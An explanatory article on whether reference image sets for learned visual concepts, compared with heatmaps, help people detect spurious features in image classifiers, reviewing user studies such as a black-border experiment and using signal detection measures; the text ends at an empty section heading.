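# Reference image sets for learned visual concepts, and whether they help people detect spurious features

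## Heatmaps, learned concepts and reference images

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "Northern Flicker" (a North American woodpecker). Most image classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its labels agree with those that people gave to a large collection of example pictures. Because nobody writes the network's rules by hand, it can become very accurate while its builders have little idea which properties of the pictures it uses, and it may use some that it shouldn't.

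To find out what a network has learned, researchers often pick one of its internal parts and collect the few dataset images that it responds to most strongly, or whose labels it matters most for. These images, or crops of them, form a reference set. If every image in the set shows red plumage, the part probably has something to do with red plumage. If they all carry a photographer's watermark, the network may have learned to use watermarks. Researchers hope that people who see reference sets will catch faults like this one, and catch more of them than people who see only heatmaps, the older and more common kind of explanation, which mark the important pixels in a single image. Several research groups have tested this, and their results conflict.

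### From pixels to a class score

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel, and it passes through a stack of layers. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, each layer holds a set of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, which are numbers that training has settled. It slides across the layer's input, and at each position it multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products:

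$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij}$$

Here the $a_i$ are the inputs and the $w_{ij}$ are the weights. A simple non-linear function then turns the sum into an activation, the filter's response at that position. A common choice keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. With inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −4, the sum and the activation are both 2. If the second input rises from 1 to 2, the sum falls to −2 and the activation is 0.

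One filter's responses at all positions make up a channel. The next layer takes all the channels as input, so its filters can respond to combinations of earlier features. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones perhaps to an eye or a feather pattern. "Unit" is the general word for a channel, a single neuron, or a direction (a weighted mixture of several neurons).

Near its end, the network reduces the image to a list of numbers, each the activation of one unit. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 of these units. Each class has a weight for every unit, and the class score is the weighted sum of the activations. The network labels the image with the highest-scoring class. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) uses these activations and weights to rank units. It calculates a unit's average contribution to a class score by averaging the unit's activation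 over the images that the network assigns to that class, then multiplying by the unit's weight for the class. A unit can therefore respond strongly to something and still add almost nothing to a class score, because its weight for that class is close to zero.

### Where and what

A heatmap, also called an attribution map or saliency map, marks which pixels of one input contributed to the model's prediction. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists half a dozen of the many ways to compute one. Occlusion is the easiest to picture. It covers part of the image and measures how far the class score drops. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the class score backwards through the network. Each unit's share is divided among its inputs in proportion to what each input added to the unit's sum, and this repeats down to the pixels.

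In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) computed a heatmap for a photograph that a network had labelled "Northern Flicker". The heatmap highlighted the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It did not show what about the head mattered, which could have been the colour of the stripe, its shape, the texture of the feathers, or some mixture of these. Nor did it distinguish this species from others, since heatmaps for bird photographs almost always highlight the head or upper body. A heatmap adds the contributions of all channels into a single picture, so if one channel responds to red and another to small dark discs, and both act on the same few pixels, the heatmap cannot separate them.

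Achtibat and colleagues call these the "where" and the "what" of an explanation. A heatmap shows the where, and a reference set is meant to show the what. For one channel that contributed to the flicker prediction, the relevant parts of the reference images were all red; for another, they were black or brown eyes. A unit's concept is the property it responds to. The researchers named these two concepts "red spot" and "black eyes", noting that the names rest on their own subjective reading of the images. For convenience, they also make the simplifying assumption that each channel encodes exactly one concept, although several channels may encode a concept jointly.

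A reference set shows what a unit responds to across a dataset, but not whether the unit contributed to a particular prediction. Achtibat and colleagues therefore pair it with a concept-conditional heatmap, which keeps only the part of the prediction that passes through one chosen unit. For the flicker, the "red spot" channel contributed at the head, as expected, but also at a red streak in the tail feathers. Dotted plumage mattered most for the label. The ordinary heatmap did not show either of these findings.

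Even with reference images and heatmaps side by side, it can remain unclear what a unit responds to. Images in a reference set usually have more than one thing in common. Singla and Feizi show a case where the images could suggest ground, water or sky, and the heatmaps showed that it was the ground. In another case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it. To see that the unit responded to the wires, the researchers needed another display, an image altered to increase the unit's activation.

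### Reference images and part prototypes

Researchers choose reference images after training to describe the network, so deleting the images does not change its predictions. Part prototypes look much the same on screen and are easy to confuse with reference images, but a part prototype is a patch pattern that the network learns during training and uses in its decisions.

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known design, ProtoPNet. The network learns ten prototypes for each class, and training forces each prototype to equal the network's internal coding of some patch of a training image, so that people can look at it. Given a new picture, the network finds the patch closest to each prototype and converts the distance $d$ into a similarity score, $\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$, where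 $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The class score is a weighted sum of these similarities, so removing a prototype may change the prediction.

Seeing the patch that the network compares images with does not tell viewers which property of the patch matters. In an example from Nauta and colleagues, a prototype cut from a photograph of a white pelican could stand for the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape. Another of their prototypes, taken from a photograph of a Spotted Catbird, looks green to people, but the network matched it to a patch of quite different colour because both had a dotted texture. The bird's name makes the match understandable in hindsight, but few viewers would have guessed the reason from the patch alone. *LucidPPN* (2024) addresses the ambiguity by building a network whose prototypes separate colour from shape and texture,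 which ordinary reference images do not do.

### Spurious features, by where they sit

Singla and Feizi call a visual feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to occur alongside the object without being part of it. Their example is a classifier that associates cows with green pasture and fails on cows at the beach. Tsoy (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, uses "shortcut" for a rule like this, which works in training but fails to generalise. A slightly wider definition best fits the experiments on people, in which a spurious feature is a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. This definition can include properties of the object itself. From here on, "artefact" means a spurious feature that experimenters insert or that data collection left in the images.

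How much a heatmap can help depends a good deal on where the feature sits.

- **In a place of its own.** A watermark is one example, a hospital's marker in the corner of a radiograph another. If the heatmap lights up the corner, the where very nearly gives away the what.
- **On top of the object.** Suppose that some bird species has red-marked males and plain females, and that the training photographs happen to show only males. A network that labels the species by its red patch has learned something spurious. Its heatmap will fall on the bird's head, which is just where a sound classifier's heatmap would fall.
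- **Nowhere in particular.** Blur, camera noise and slight lens distortion affect the whole picture, and a heatmap has no special region to mark.

*A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) contrasts local and diffuse features in an experiment with small photographs. The local shortcut was a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The global shortcut was faint noise over the whole image, with a different pattern for each class. Some features fall between the two, such as the blur that Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) applied only to the background of their pictures in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. The blur technically has a location, but they class it as "non-visible", unlike a text tag or a pattern of stripes.

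In principle, a reference set could expose any of these. Eight red-headed males in a row might make a viewer wonder where the females are, and eight blurred pictures might look odd together. That doesn't mean people would notice, and Singla and Feizi warn that their own combination of example images and heatmaps may miss signals without a spatial form, such as gender or race.

### What the viewer has to do

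Detecting a spurious feature from a reference set takes three separate achievements, and a person can fail at any of them.

Müller (2025) points out in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* that the common theme in a set of varied image snippets may not be obvious, and that people have to work it out by combining information across the snippets. With the red-headed males, the viewer has to identify the red as the common theme, not the branch that half of the birds are sitting on.

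The viewer must also infer that the model uses the shared property to assign the label in question. Because of the weights discussed above, a strong response to red does not prove that red affects the class score. A reference set supports this inference better if the researchers chose images in which the unit contributed a lot to the class score, not just images on which it responded strongly.

Then the viewer must judge that the model should not use the property. The viewer cannot decide this by looking at the images alone. Someone who does not know that the females are plain will see eight red heads and conclude that the network has learned the species well. Adebayo and colleagues say that calling a signal spurious ultimately takes domain expertise. Their own example, a hospital tag on a radiograph of a hand, is easy because anyone can see that a tag has no bearing on the patient's age.

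Experimenters can do much of this work for participants. An artefact is disclosed if participants know which spurious feature to look for, and undisclosed if they do not. Someone told to "check whether the model relies on the watermark" does not have to think of the watermark as a candidate or decide that it is illegitimate evidence. They mostly have to infer whether the model uses it. Adebayo and colleagues describe a harder situation, in which an engineer receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. She has to do the earlier steps herself, so success with a disclosed artefact is evidence about only part of her task.

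### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose participants see explanations from several models and say whether each model relies on a certain feature. The hit rate is the share of "yes" answers for models that do rely on it, and the false-alarm rate is the share for models that do not.

A high hit rate on its own proves little, because anyone can reach 100% by always answering yes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard remedy, which comes from the psychology of perception. The theory assumes that each case leaves the viewer with some strength of evidence, and that the viewer answers yes when the evidence exceeds a private threshold, the criterion. Lowering the criterion raises hits and false alarms together. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of model apart, is a different quantity:

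$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the hit rate and $F$ is the false-alarm rate. The function $z$ converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.9)$ is about 1.28. A $d'$ of 0 means the viewer cannot tell the models apart.

A practice exercise in WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online statistics tutorial, has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. That gives 1.28 − (−0.52), or about 1.81. Call this group A and put two invented groups beside it:

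| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 1.81 |
| B | 70% | 10% | 1.81 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 0 |

A and B discriminate equally well, though B is more reluctant to say yes, and C has learned nothing from the explanations. Hit rates alone hide this, because A and C have the same hit rate and B's is clearly lower. The percentage of correct answers can also mislead. A group with 99% hits and 70% false alarms has nearly the same $d'$ as A, but with equal numbers of both kinds of model it would be right only about 65% of the time, compared with 80% for A.

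The index $d'$ is independent of the criterion only if the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of model, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that researchers cannot test this with yes/no answers. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite z-score, so researchers often need to apply a correction in small studies before computing $d'$.

A display can shift people's criterion without improving their discrimination. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of sixteen words, some with an AI system's recommendation and some without help. Accuracy and $d'$ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying yes. The task involved no heatmaps or reference images, but a row of pictures that all contain a watermark could plausibly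 have the same effect on people judging whether a model relies on watermarks. In a study that showed participants only faulty models, this effect would be counted as success.

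## What people can read from the images that activate a unit most

People must recognise that a reference set is about watermarks before they can object to a model's use of them. Several groups have tested this recognition step by itself, on ordinary classifiers without planted artefacts. Their participants had to work out what a unit responds to, whereas Singla and Feizi asked crowdworkers to say whether it should. Most of the experiments used the images that activate a unit most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues propose an alternative, relevance maximisation (RelMax), which selects the images in which the unit contributes most to a chosen output.

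### A choice between two new images

The standard test comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021). For one unit of a network, the participant sees a panel of images that activate it strongly and a panel of images that barely activate it. The participant then chooses which of two new images also activates the unit strongly. Guessing is right half the time. Participants don't have to put the concept into words, and the unit's activations determine the correct answer.

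The researchers were mainly interested in synthetic images, which a program makes by adjusting pixels to maximize the unit's activation. They included photographs from the dataset for comparison, but the photographs explained the units better. People chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) reports that a further study by Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) similarly found that synthetic images offer little explanatory advantage over strongly activating photographs.

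Two years later, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the same test on 80 units from each of nine vision models in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Participants scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which splits an image into square patches and combines information across them. The researchers concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret. Still, scores of 80% or more seemed to show that reference images help people recognize what activates a unit.

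### Solving the test by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, argue that such scores overstate what people understand. In a trial they reproduce from the 2023 study, the weakly activating images show that the unit is not a corn detector, which is enough to solve the trial. The strongly activating images share no pattern that is easy to put into words. A participant can succeed by sorting pictures into familiar categories and rejecting the wrong one, without any idea what the unit responds to.

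To measure how much this matters, the researchers repeated the test for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the top images in the strongly activating panel with images from the middle of the ranking, around place 25,000 out of 50,000. These images carry little or no information about the unit, so people who relied on understanding it should have fallen to 50%. For ResNet-50, 62 people scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0). For ViT-B/32, 46 people scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials (51.3 to 55.9).

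The test's baseline is above 50% and differs between models. Colin and colleagues subtract it from the 2023 scores. ResNet-50 then scores 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 27, which reverses their order. But the reversal depends on how the gain is measured. ResNet-50's baseline is 60%, so it could gain at most 40 points, while ViT-B/32 could gain about 46. Each gained roughly 57% of the points available to it, so by this measure they tie.

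The control is also consistent with much of the older result. People reached 60% on ResNet-50 with a useless panel and 83% with the real one, so they did learn something from the strongly activating images, though perhaps not very much. If a unit responds to red plumage, someone who believes it responds to birds will still choose a photograph of a red bird over one of a tractor, and be marked correct. This is a serious weakness for catching spurious features, because the viewer needs to see the difference between "bird" and "red".

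### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that participants can't solve by elimination. In both, participants first see nine photographs that strongly activate a unit, nine heatmaps that mark where the unit responds in them, and one synthetic image. In the first task, they then get a new photograph and click where they think the unit responds. In the second, they describe the unit in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

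The units were directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to express the first network's activations as a mixture of a few directions out of several thousand. The hope is that each direction stands for one thing. The researchers took 559 photographs from across the classes of ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and for each one tested the three directions that mattered most for the first network's prediction. About 440 people took part, and 377 passed the quality checks.

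The score for a click starts from a heatmap of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of the heatmap's pixels that are no brighter than the clicked one, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for a pixel of average brightness. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on a spot of average brightness therefore scores 0.5, whether the unit responds to a small or large area. Suppose the average lies at $p_\mu = 0.7$, as it might if a few pixels are very bright. A click at $p = 0.85$ then scores 0.75, and one at $p = 0.35$ scores 0.25. Someone who clicked at random on this heatmap would average 0.40, below the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues treat as chance, because most of its pixels are darker than the average.

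Participants' descriptions are measured for "plausibility" and "agreement". Plausibility is the similarity between a participant's description and the unit's nine photographs, cropped around the spot where the unit responds most. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, calculates this similarity. Descriptions paired with another unit's photographs score 0.19 on average. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same unit.

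| Model | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 0.80 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 0.86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 0.71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 0.80 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 0.80 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 0.71 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The two supervised models learned from labelled pictures. The other four are foundation models, which are general-purpose networks that learned from pictures alone (the DINO models) or from pictures with text (CLIP and SigLIP). All four scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of matching size, on clicks and on both measures of description. The scores did not correlate significantly with the models' performance at classification or segmentation (outlining objects), but six models are too few to rule out a correlation.

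People's clicks scored well above 0.5 for every model, so people do learn something from these displays about where a unit will respond next. This can't be credited to the photographs alone, because everyone also saw the heatmaps and the synthetic image. Understanding may not explain the whole score either. Directions that matter for a prediction probably often respond to the main object, so a person who just clicked on the main object might do quite well. A version with uninformative photographs, like the control for the older test, would show how well people can score this way.

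Plausibility has a different weakness, because CLIP compares a description with the same nine photographs the participant saw. If all nine birds sit on branches, "branches" may fit the pictures as well as "red heads" does, even if the unit does not respond to branches. Colin and colleagues concede that an outside model cannot determine a unit's true meaning, and they call the measure a practical proxy.

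The confidence ratings are perhaps the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to audit models with reference sets, because they show that viewers can be confident in a wrong reading. People were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility.

Locality, the degree to which a model's units respond to small areas rather than whole scenes, had a correlation of 0.91 with the click score. Part of that correlation may arise because the researchers computed both measures from the same kind of heatmap. When they scored the clicks against a different kind of heatmap, ViT-B's score fell from 0.86 to 0.74. The rank correlation between the old and new orderings of the six models was 0.71, which is not significant with so few models. If the pattern holds, units that respond to blur or camera noise would be among the hardest to read.

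### Photographs with and without heatmaps

Only one of these experiments varied the heatmaps while keeping the photographs the same. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a network whose class scores are exact sums of contributions from learned concepts. The researchers drew 100 concepts at random from an early layer and 100 from a late one, and showed each concept using the ten photographs that activate it most. One version had a heatmap under each photograph marking the pixels that contributed to the concept's activation, and the other had only the photographs. No participant saw both versions of the same concept. Participants rated how "interpretable and consistent" each concept was from 1 to 5, and 38 people completed the survey.

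Heatmaps raised the ratings by about half a point on average for early-layer concepts and by less for late-layer ones. In two early-layer cases the gain was much larger: three points for ten photographs that shared some kind of background, which the heatmaps marked, and two and a half for upward-facing curves. An example in the instructions to participants suggests that heatmaps help by ruling out some of the concepts that the photographs could represent. The pictures in the example seem at first to be about the colour black, but the heatmaps cover only some of the black areas, so black cannot be the answer.

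The size of the gain is uncertain. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues plot the comparison only for concepts with an average rating of 2.5 or lower from photographs alone. The 38 people were split into ten groups with different questions, so about four people rated each version of a concept. Some concepts will have had a low average only because those four were strict, and another four would be likely to rate them higher with or without heatmaps. The study also measured how clear people found a concept, not whether they understood it correctly, and the DINOv2 result shows that the two can differ greatly.

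Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, did check answers. Their 58 participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and five candidate concepts from the same class, each represented by ten sample images, and had to find the candidate that matched. They also said which candidates they could recognise and described those in a word or two. The concepts came from three automatic methods:

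| Method | Correct matches | Recognisable concepts | Agreement on descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58% | 50% | 0.41 |
| MCD | 34% | 62% | 0.47 |
| ConEx | 72% | 70% | 0.52 |

A single guess among five candidates would be right 20% of the time, but participants could select up to three or none, so the chance level depends on how the researchers scored multiple answers. People found MCD's concepts recognisable more often than ACE's but matched them correctly far less often. Here too, people's feeling that they recognised a concept was a poor guide to whether they had understood it.

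ConEx probably leads partly because its concepts begin as words, which ought to make them easy to name. It starts with phrases that a language model proposes for a class, such as "floppy ears", and then looks for those things in photographs. It would therefore miss a spurious feature that the language model didn't propose. All three groups of concepts came with a highlighted photograph, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done with heatmaps alone.

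### Agreement by accident

Some of the difficulty comes from the reference sets themselves, and viewers cannot remove it by being more careful. Suppose a property, such as grass, appears in a fraction $q$ of a dataset's images, and grass does not affect the unit's activation. If each of the $k$ reference images contains grass with probability $q$, independently of the others, then all of them contain it with probability $q^k$.

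| Share of images with the property | 5 reference images | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Five images are unlikely to all share a property by chance if half of all images have it. If 90% have it, a set would need 29 images to bring the probability of such a coincidence below 5%.

A viewer also considers several properties at once, such as colour, lighting, setting and camera angle. If 20 properties each appear in half of all images, the five images in a set will all share about 0.6 properties by chance, on average ($20 \times 0.5^5$). If the properties are also independent of one another, there is a 47% chance that the five images share at least one, which could mislead the viewer.

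Real reference sets are worse than this because their images are selected for how strongly they activate the unit, not drawn independently. If water appears in a tenth of all photographs but in nine tenths of the photographs of ducks, the relevant $q$ for a unit that responds to ducks is 0.9, and five reference images will all show water 59% of the time. A unit that responds to water with ducks swimming on it could produce the same set. Most spurious features have this structure, since what accompanies the object in the training data tends to accompany it in the reference set too.

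Weakly activating images can help, since a unit is unlikely to respond to a property that also appears in them. If a fraction $q$ of images have a property that the unit ignores, the probability that it appears in all of five strongly activating images and none of five weakly activating ones is $q^5(1-q)^5$, which is at most 0.1% for any $q$. Participants in the 2021 and 2023 tests saw both kinds of image, while those who worked with DINOv2 or FaCT saw only strongly activating ones.

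The calculation again assumes independence, which is again a problem in the duck example. The images that activate a duck unit least will tend to show neither ducks nor water (they might be photographs of corn), so the viewer can't use them to work out which of the two matters. The viewer needs images of water without ducks and ducks without water, and there is no reason to expect a ranking by activation to place these at either end. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite Fong and Vedaldi's earlier recommendation to show images from several levels of activation, not only the extremes. If the unit responds to ducks, images of ducks on grass may well appear at the levels in between.

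### Units that respond to several things

Unlike the units discussed so far, many units respond to more than one concept. A single channel might respond both to red plumage and to traffic lights, which have little in common beyond their colour, or to two things with nothing in common. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features than it has neurons and so has to spread them over shared neurons.

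A reference set can completely omit one of the things a channel responds to. If red plumage activates the channel slightly more than traffic lights do, and the dataset contains enough red birds, all nine top images will show birds. The reading "red plumage" is then correct but incomplete, and it will mislead anyone who wants to know why the channel was active on a street scene. If the two responses are about equally strong, the set will contain both birds and traffic lights, so the viewer can at least see that something is wrong.

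Achtibat and colleagues' simplifying assumption of one concept per channel therefore matters in practice. In the FaCT survey, participants also rated 60 ordinary channels and found them far less interpretable than the directions from a sparse autoencoder. Such directions are now the common remedy for mixed responses, but they can change when the autoencoder is retrained. When Colin and colleagues trained each autoencoder again from a different random start, only about half of the directions for CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match in the second run, against 84% for DINOv2. If a direction disappears on retraining, it is hard to be sure that it corresponds to something the model has learned.

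Top images also depend on the collection searched. For example, a channel's top images could be birds in a wildlife collection and traffic lights in a collection of street photographs, and either set would look like a complete answer. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the same effect with text. They collected the sentences that most activated neurons in the language model BERT, and found that a neuron's top sentences would share one obvious theme in one dataset and a different theme in another.

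### Directions that follow a correlated feature

Researchers often start from a word, such as "car", and look for the matching direction, rather than starting from a unit and asking what it means. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier, to separate the network's activations on images with a car from those on images without one. The probe's weights define a direction called a concept activation vector. If the probe classifies new images accurately, researchers usually assume that the direction represents cars.

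Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show how unsafe that is. For the concept "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then trained a second probe without any images of horses, using as positive examples 50 horse-free images that the first probe had classified as horses. They did this for 148 concepts in ResNet-50. On new images, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and those trained without their concept were right 74% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

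The directions themselves were also similar. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Much of what an ordinary probe learns about horses seems to be their usual surroundings. In another experiment, placing the test objects on random backgrounds reduced the accuracy of ordinary probes from 83% to 55%.

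For "car", the top images mostly showed street scenes, with cars among roads and buildings. The researchers had also trained a second "car" direction with outlines of the cars, and its top images were full of shiny car parts. Comparing the two sets suggests that the first direction is partly about streets. Someone who saw only the first set could easily miss this, because the researchers had ranked only images with cars in them ($q = 1$ in the calculation above), so every picture contained a car. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias, because someone who has trained a probe to find cars already expects to see them.

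The researchers judged that top images gave an overview of a direction but were less effective at exposing spurious correlations than synthetic images and heatmaps. They based this on their own inspection of the displays and did not test participants. Their best example is "building", for which the heatmaps repeatedly highlighted the upper corners of the photographs. The researchers suspect that the direction was responding to the sky there as a sign that the picture had been taken outdoors. Sky in all of the top images would not seem odd, because photographs of buildings usually have sky at the top.

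## The black-border experiment: reference images against four heatmap methods

Knowing what a unit responds to helps an auditor only if it leads to a correct verdict on the model. Achtibat and colleagues tested people's verdicts directly by asking them whether a thick black border around a picture had affected a classifier's prediction. They gave people either a display with reference images or one of four ordinary heatmaps. People with the reference images did much better, but their display also differed from the heatmaps in several other ways.

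### Two models and a border

Both classifiers started as VGG-16, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and were trained for one more pass. For one model, the researchers picked 30 classes at random and added the border only to training pictures from those classes. A border then narrows the possible answers from 1,000 to 30, so the network can gain accuracy by using it. For the other model, they added the border to every training picture, so it carries no information about the class, and the network also adapts to its presence.

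The test pictures came from the same 30 classes and all had the border, so the picture itself gave no clue about which model had classified it. The border was 9 pixels wide and covered about 15% of each 224-by-224-pixel picture.

The researchers also checked that each question had a right answer. For the pictures shown from the first model, cropping out the border lowered the class score by at least 20%, and by 31.2% on average. For the second model, the score changed by less than 2%. This check is good practice, but it meant participants saw only clear cases. Nobody had to judge a model whose score would fall by 5% or 10%, and those cases are probably the difficult ones in a real audit.

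### What the participants saw

The 125 participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who took part between 19 and 26 September 2022. They were randomly assigned to five groups of 25, and each group saw only one kind of explanation. After instructions on how to read it, each person judged 14 randomly selected pictures, seven from each model. For each picture, they answered yes or no to whether the border had affected the prediction, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation from 0 to 9. The researchers analysed only completed sessions. They do not report how many people dropped out, or any checks on whether participants were paying attention.

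Four groups saw one heatmap for each picture, made with a different method for each group. One method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Integrated Gradients fades the picture in from a blank one, here in 100 steps, and adds up how sensitive the score is to each pixel along the way. SHAP divides the picture into patches, here about 100, greys them out in many different orders, and credits each patch with its average effect on the score. Grad-CAM uses the responses of a late layer and produces a coarse, blurry map.

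The fifth group saw a display made with concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method behind concept-conditional heatmaps. It showed the four channels in one late layer that contributed most to the prediction. Each channel came with its concept-conditional heatmap, a copy of the input picture masked to show only the relevant parts, similarly masked reference images chosen by contribution to the output (RelMax), and a short text label.

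### The results

Each group gave 175 answers about each model. Achtibat and colleagues state the rates for CRP, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients in their text. The rates for LRP and SHAP follow from the published accuracy and F1 score (a measure that combines hits and errors), because only one pair of whole-number counts out of 175 fits both figures.

| Display | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct answers | $d'$ |
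|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference images | 89.1% | 27.4% | 80.9% | 1.83 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 47.4% | 63.7% | 0.73 |
| SHAP | 68.6% | 52.0% | 58.3% | 0.43 |
| LRP | 69.7% | 56.6% | 56.6% | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 50.3% | 51.7% | 0.09 |

On average, people got about 11 of 14 pictures right with the CRP display, 9 with Grad-CAM, and 7, no better than chance, with Integrated Gradients. Each person saw seven pictures from each model, so the share of correct answers equals the balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two models), and someone who always said yes would score 50%.

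The CRP display also has the highest sensitivity index $d'$, calculated here from each group's pooled answers, so its high hit rate did not come only from people being more willing to say yes. People using it said yes in 58% of trials, compared with 61% for Grad-CAM. Its hit rate was 14 points higher than Grad-CAM's and its false-alarm rate was 20 points lower, so more of the improvement came from people correctly saying no when the model ignored the border.

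Achtibat and colleagues observe that with every method, people were right more often about the model that used the border than about the model that didn't. They infer that it is easier to detect that a model uses the border than to rule it out. A general tendency to answer yes would produce the same pattern, and would be unsurprising, since the question names the border and every picture has one. The LRP group said yes in 63% of trials, including most of the trials in which the border had no effect.

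The heatmaps probably caused some of those false alarms. The researchers note that the heatmaps occasionally put disproportionate relevance on the border for the model that had not learned to use it. A viewer who trusted such a heatmap would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model used the border.

### Why the heatmaps did so badly

People reached only 64% with the best of the four heatmap methods. This is surprising because a border occupies its own part of the image, which should make it an easy case for heatmaps.

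The methods' settings explain some of this. SHAP's patches cut the border into many pieces, and greying out one leaves the rest visible, so the class score may hardly change. Integrated Gradients tends to produce noisy maps that are hard to read whatever the image shows. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse because people usually apply it at the last convolutional layer, where each cell in VGG-16 corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide. The border was only 9 pixels wide.

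Different settings might therefore have narrowed the gap. If SHAP had treated the whole border as one patch, its heatmap would probably have revealed the border's influence. But an auditor looking for unknown faults couldn't draw the patches that way, because doing so requires already suspecting the border. The poor scores are a reason to be wary of standard heatmaps with ordinary settings, but they don't show that heatmaps in general cannot reveal a border.

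### Confidence and clarity

The ratings, as percentages of the scale, bear little relation to how well people did.

| Display | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference images | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

People using Integrated Gradients were the most confident and performed the worst. Their confidence exceeded that of people using CRP by less than the standard error of either figure, so the order of those two means little. People who were in effect guessing felt as sure as people who were right four times out of five, which should worry an auditor. In the experiments on DINOv2, too, people were most confident about a model whose units they read badly.

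Ranking the methods by clarity almost exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy. Participants rated CRP least clear, though its rating was too close to Grad-CAM's to separate the two, and they rated the two finely detailed heatmaps, LRP and Integrated Gradients, clearest. A team that chose its auditing tool by asking people which explanation was clearest would end up with one of the two least useful methods in this experiment. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, so the ratings are not direct comparisons, and five methods are too few to establish a general rule.

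Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the CRP display may have overwhelmed some participants because it contains so much information and takes time to work through. Lapuschkin (2024), one of the study's authors, summarizes the result in the lecture slides *From Concepts to Prototypes* as "Users Agree! Concept-based is more informative", and adds that it is also more work. The accuracy figures support the claim that the display is more informative. The claim that users agreed is less certain, because they rated the display least clear.

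Participants saw only four of the layer's 512 channels. Across 250 predictions of an ordinary VGG-16, it took an average of 58 channels to account for 85% of the contributions in favour of the prediction. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because switching off only the top 14 reduced the model's output by 85%, but that is still more than three times as many as participants saw. The border probably appeared in the top four because the researchers had selected pictures on which it had a large effect. If a model relied on an artefact only weakly, the channel responsible might rank twentieth, and this display would not show it.

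### Which part of the display helped

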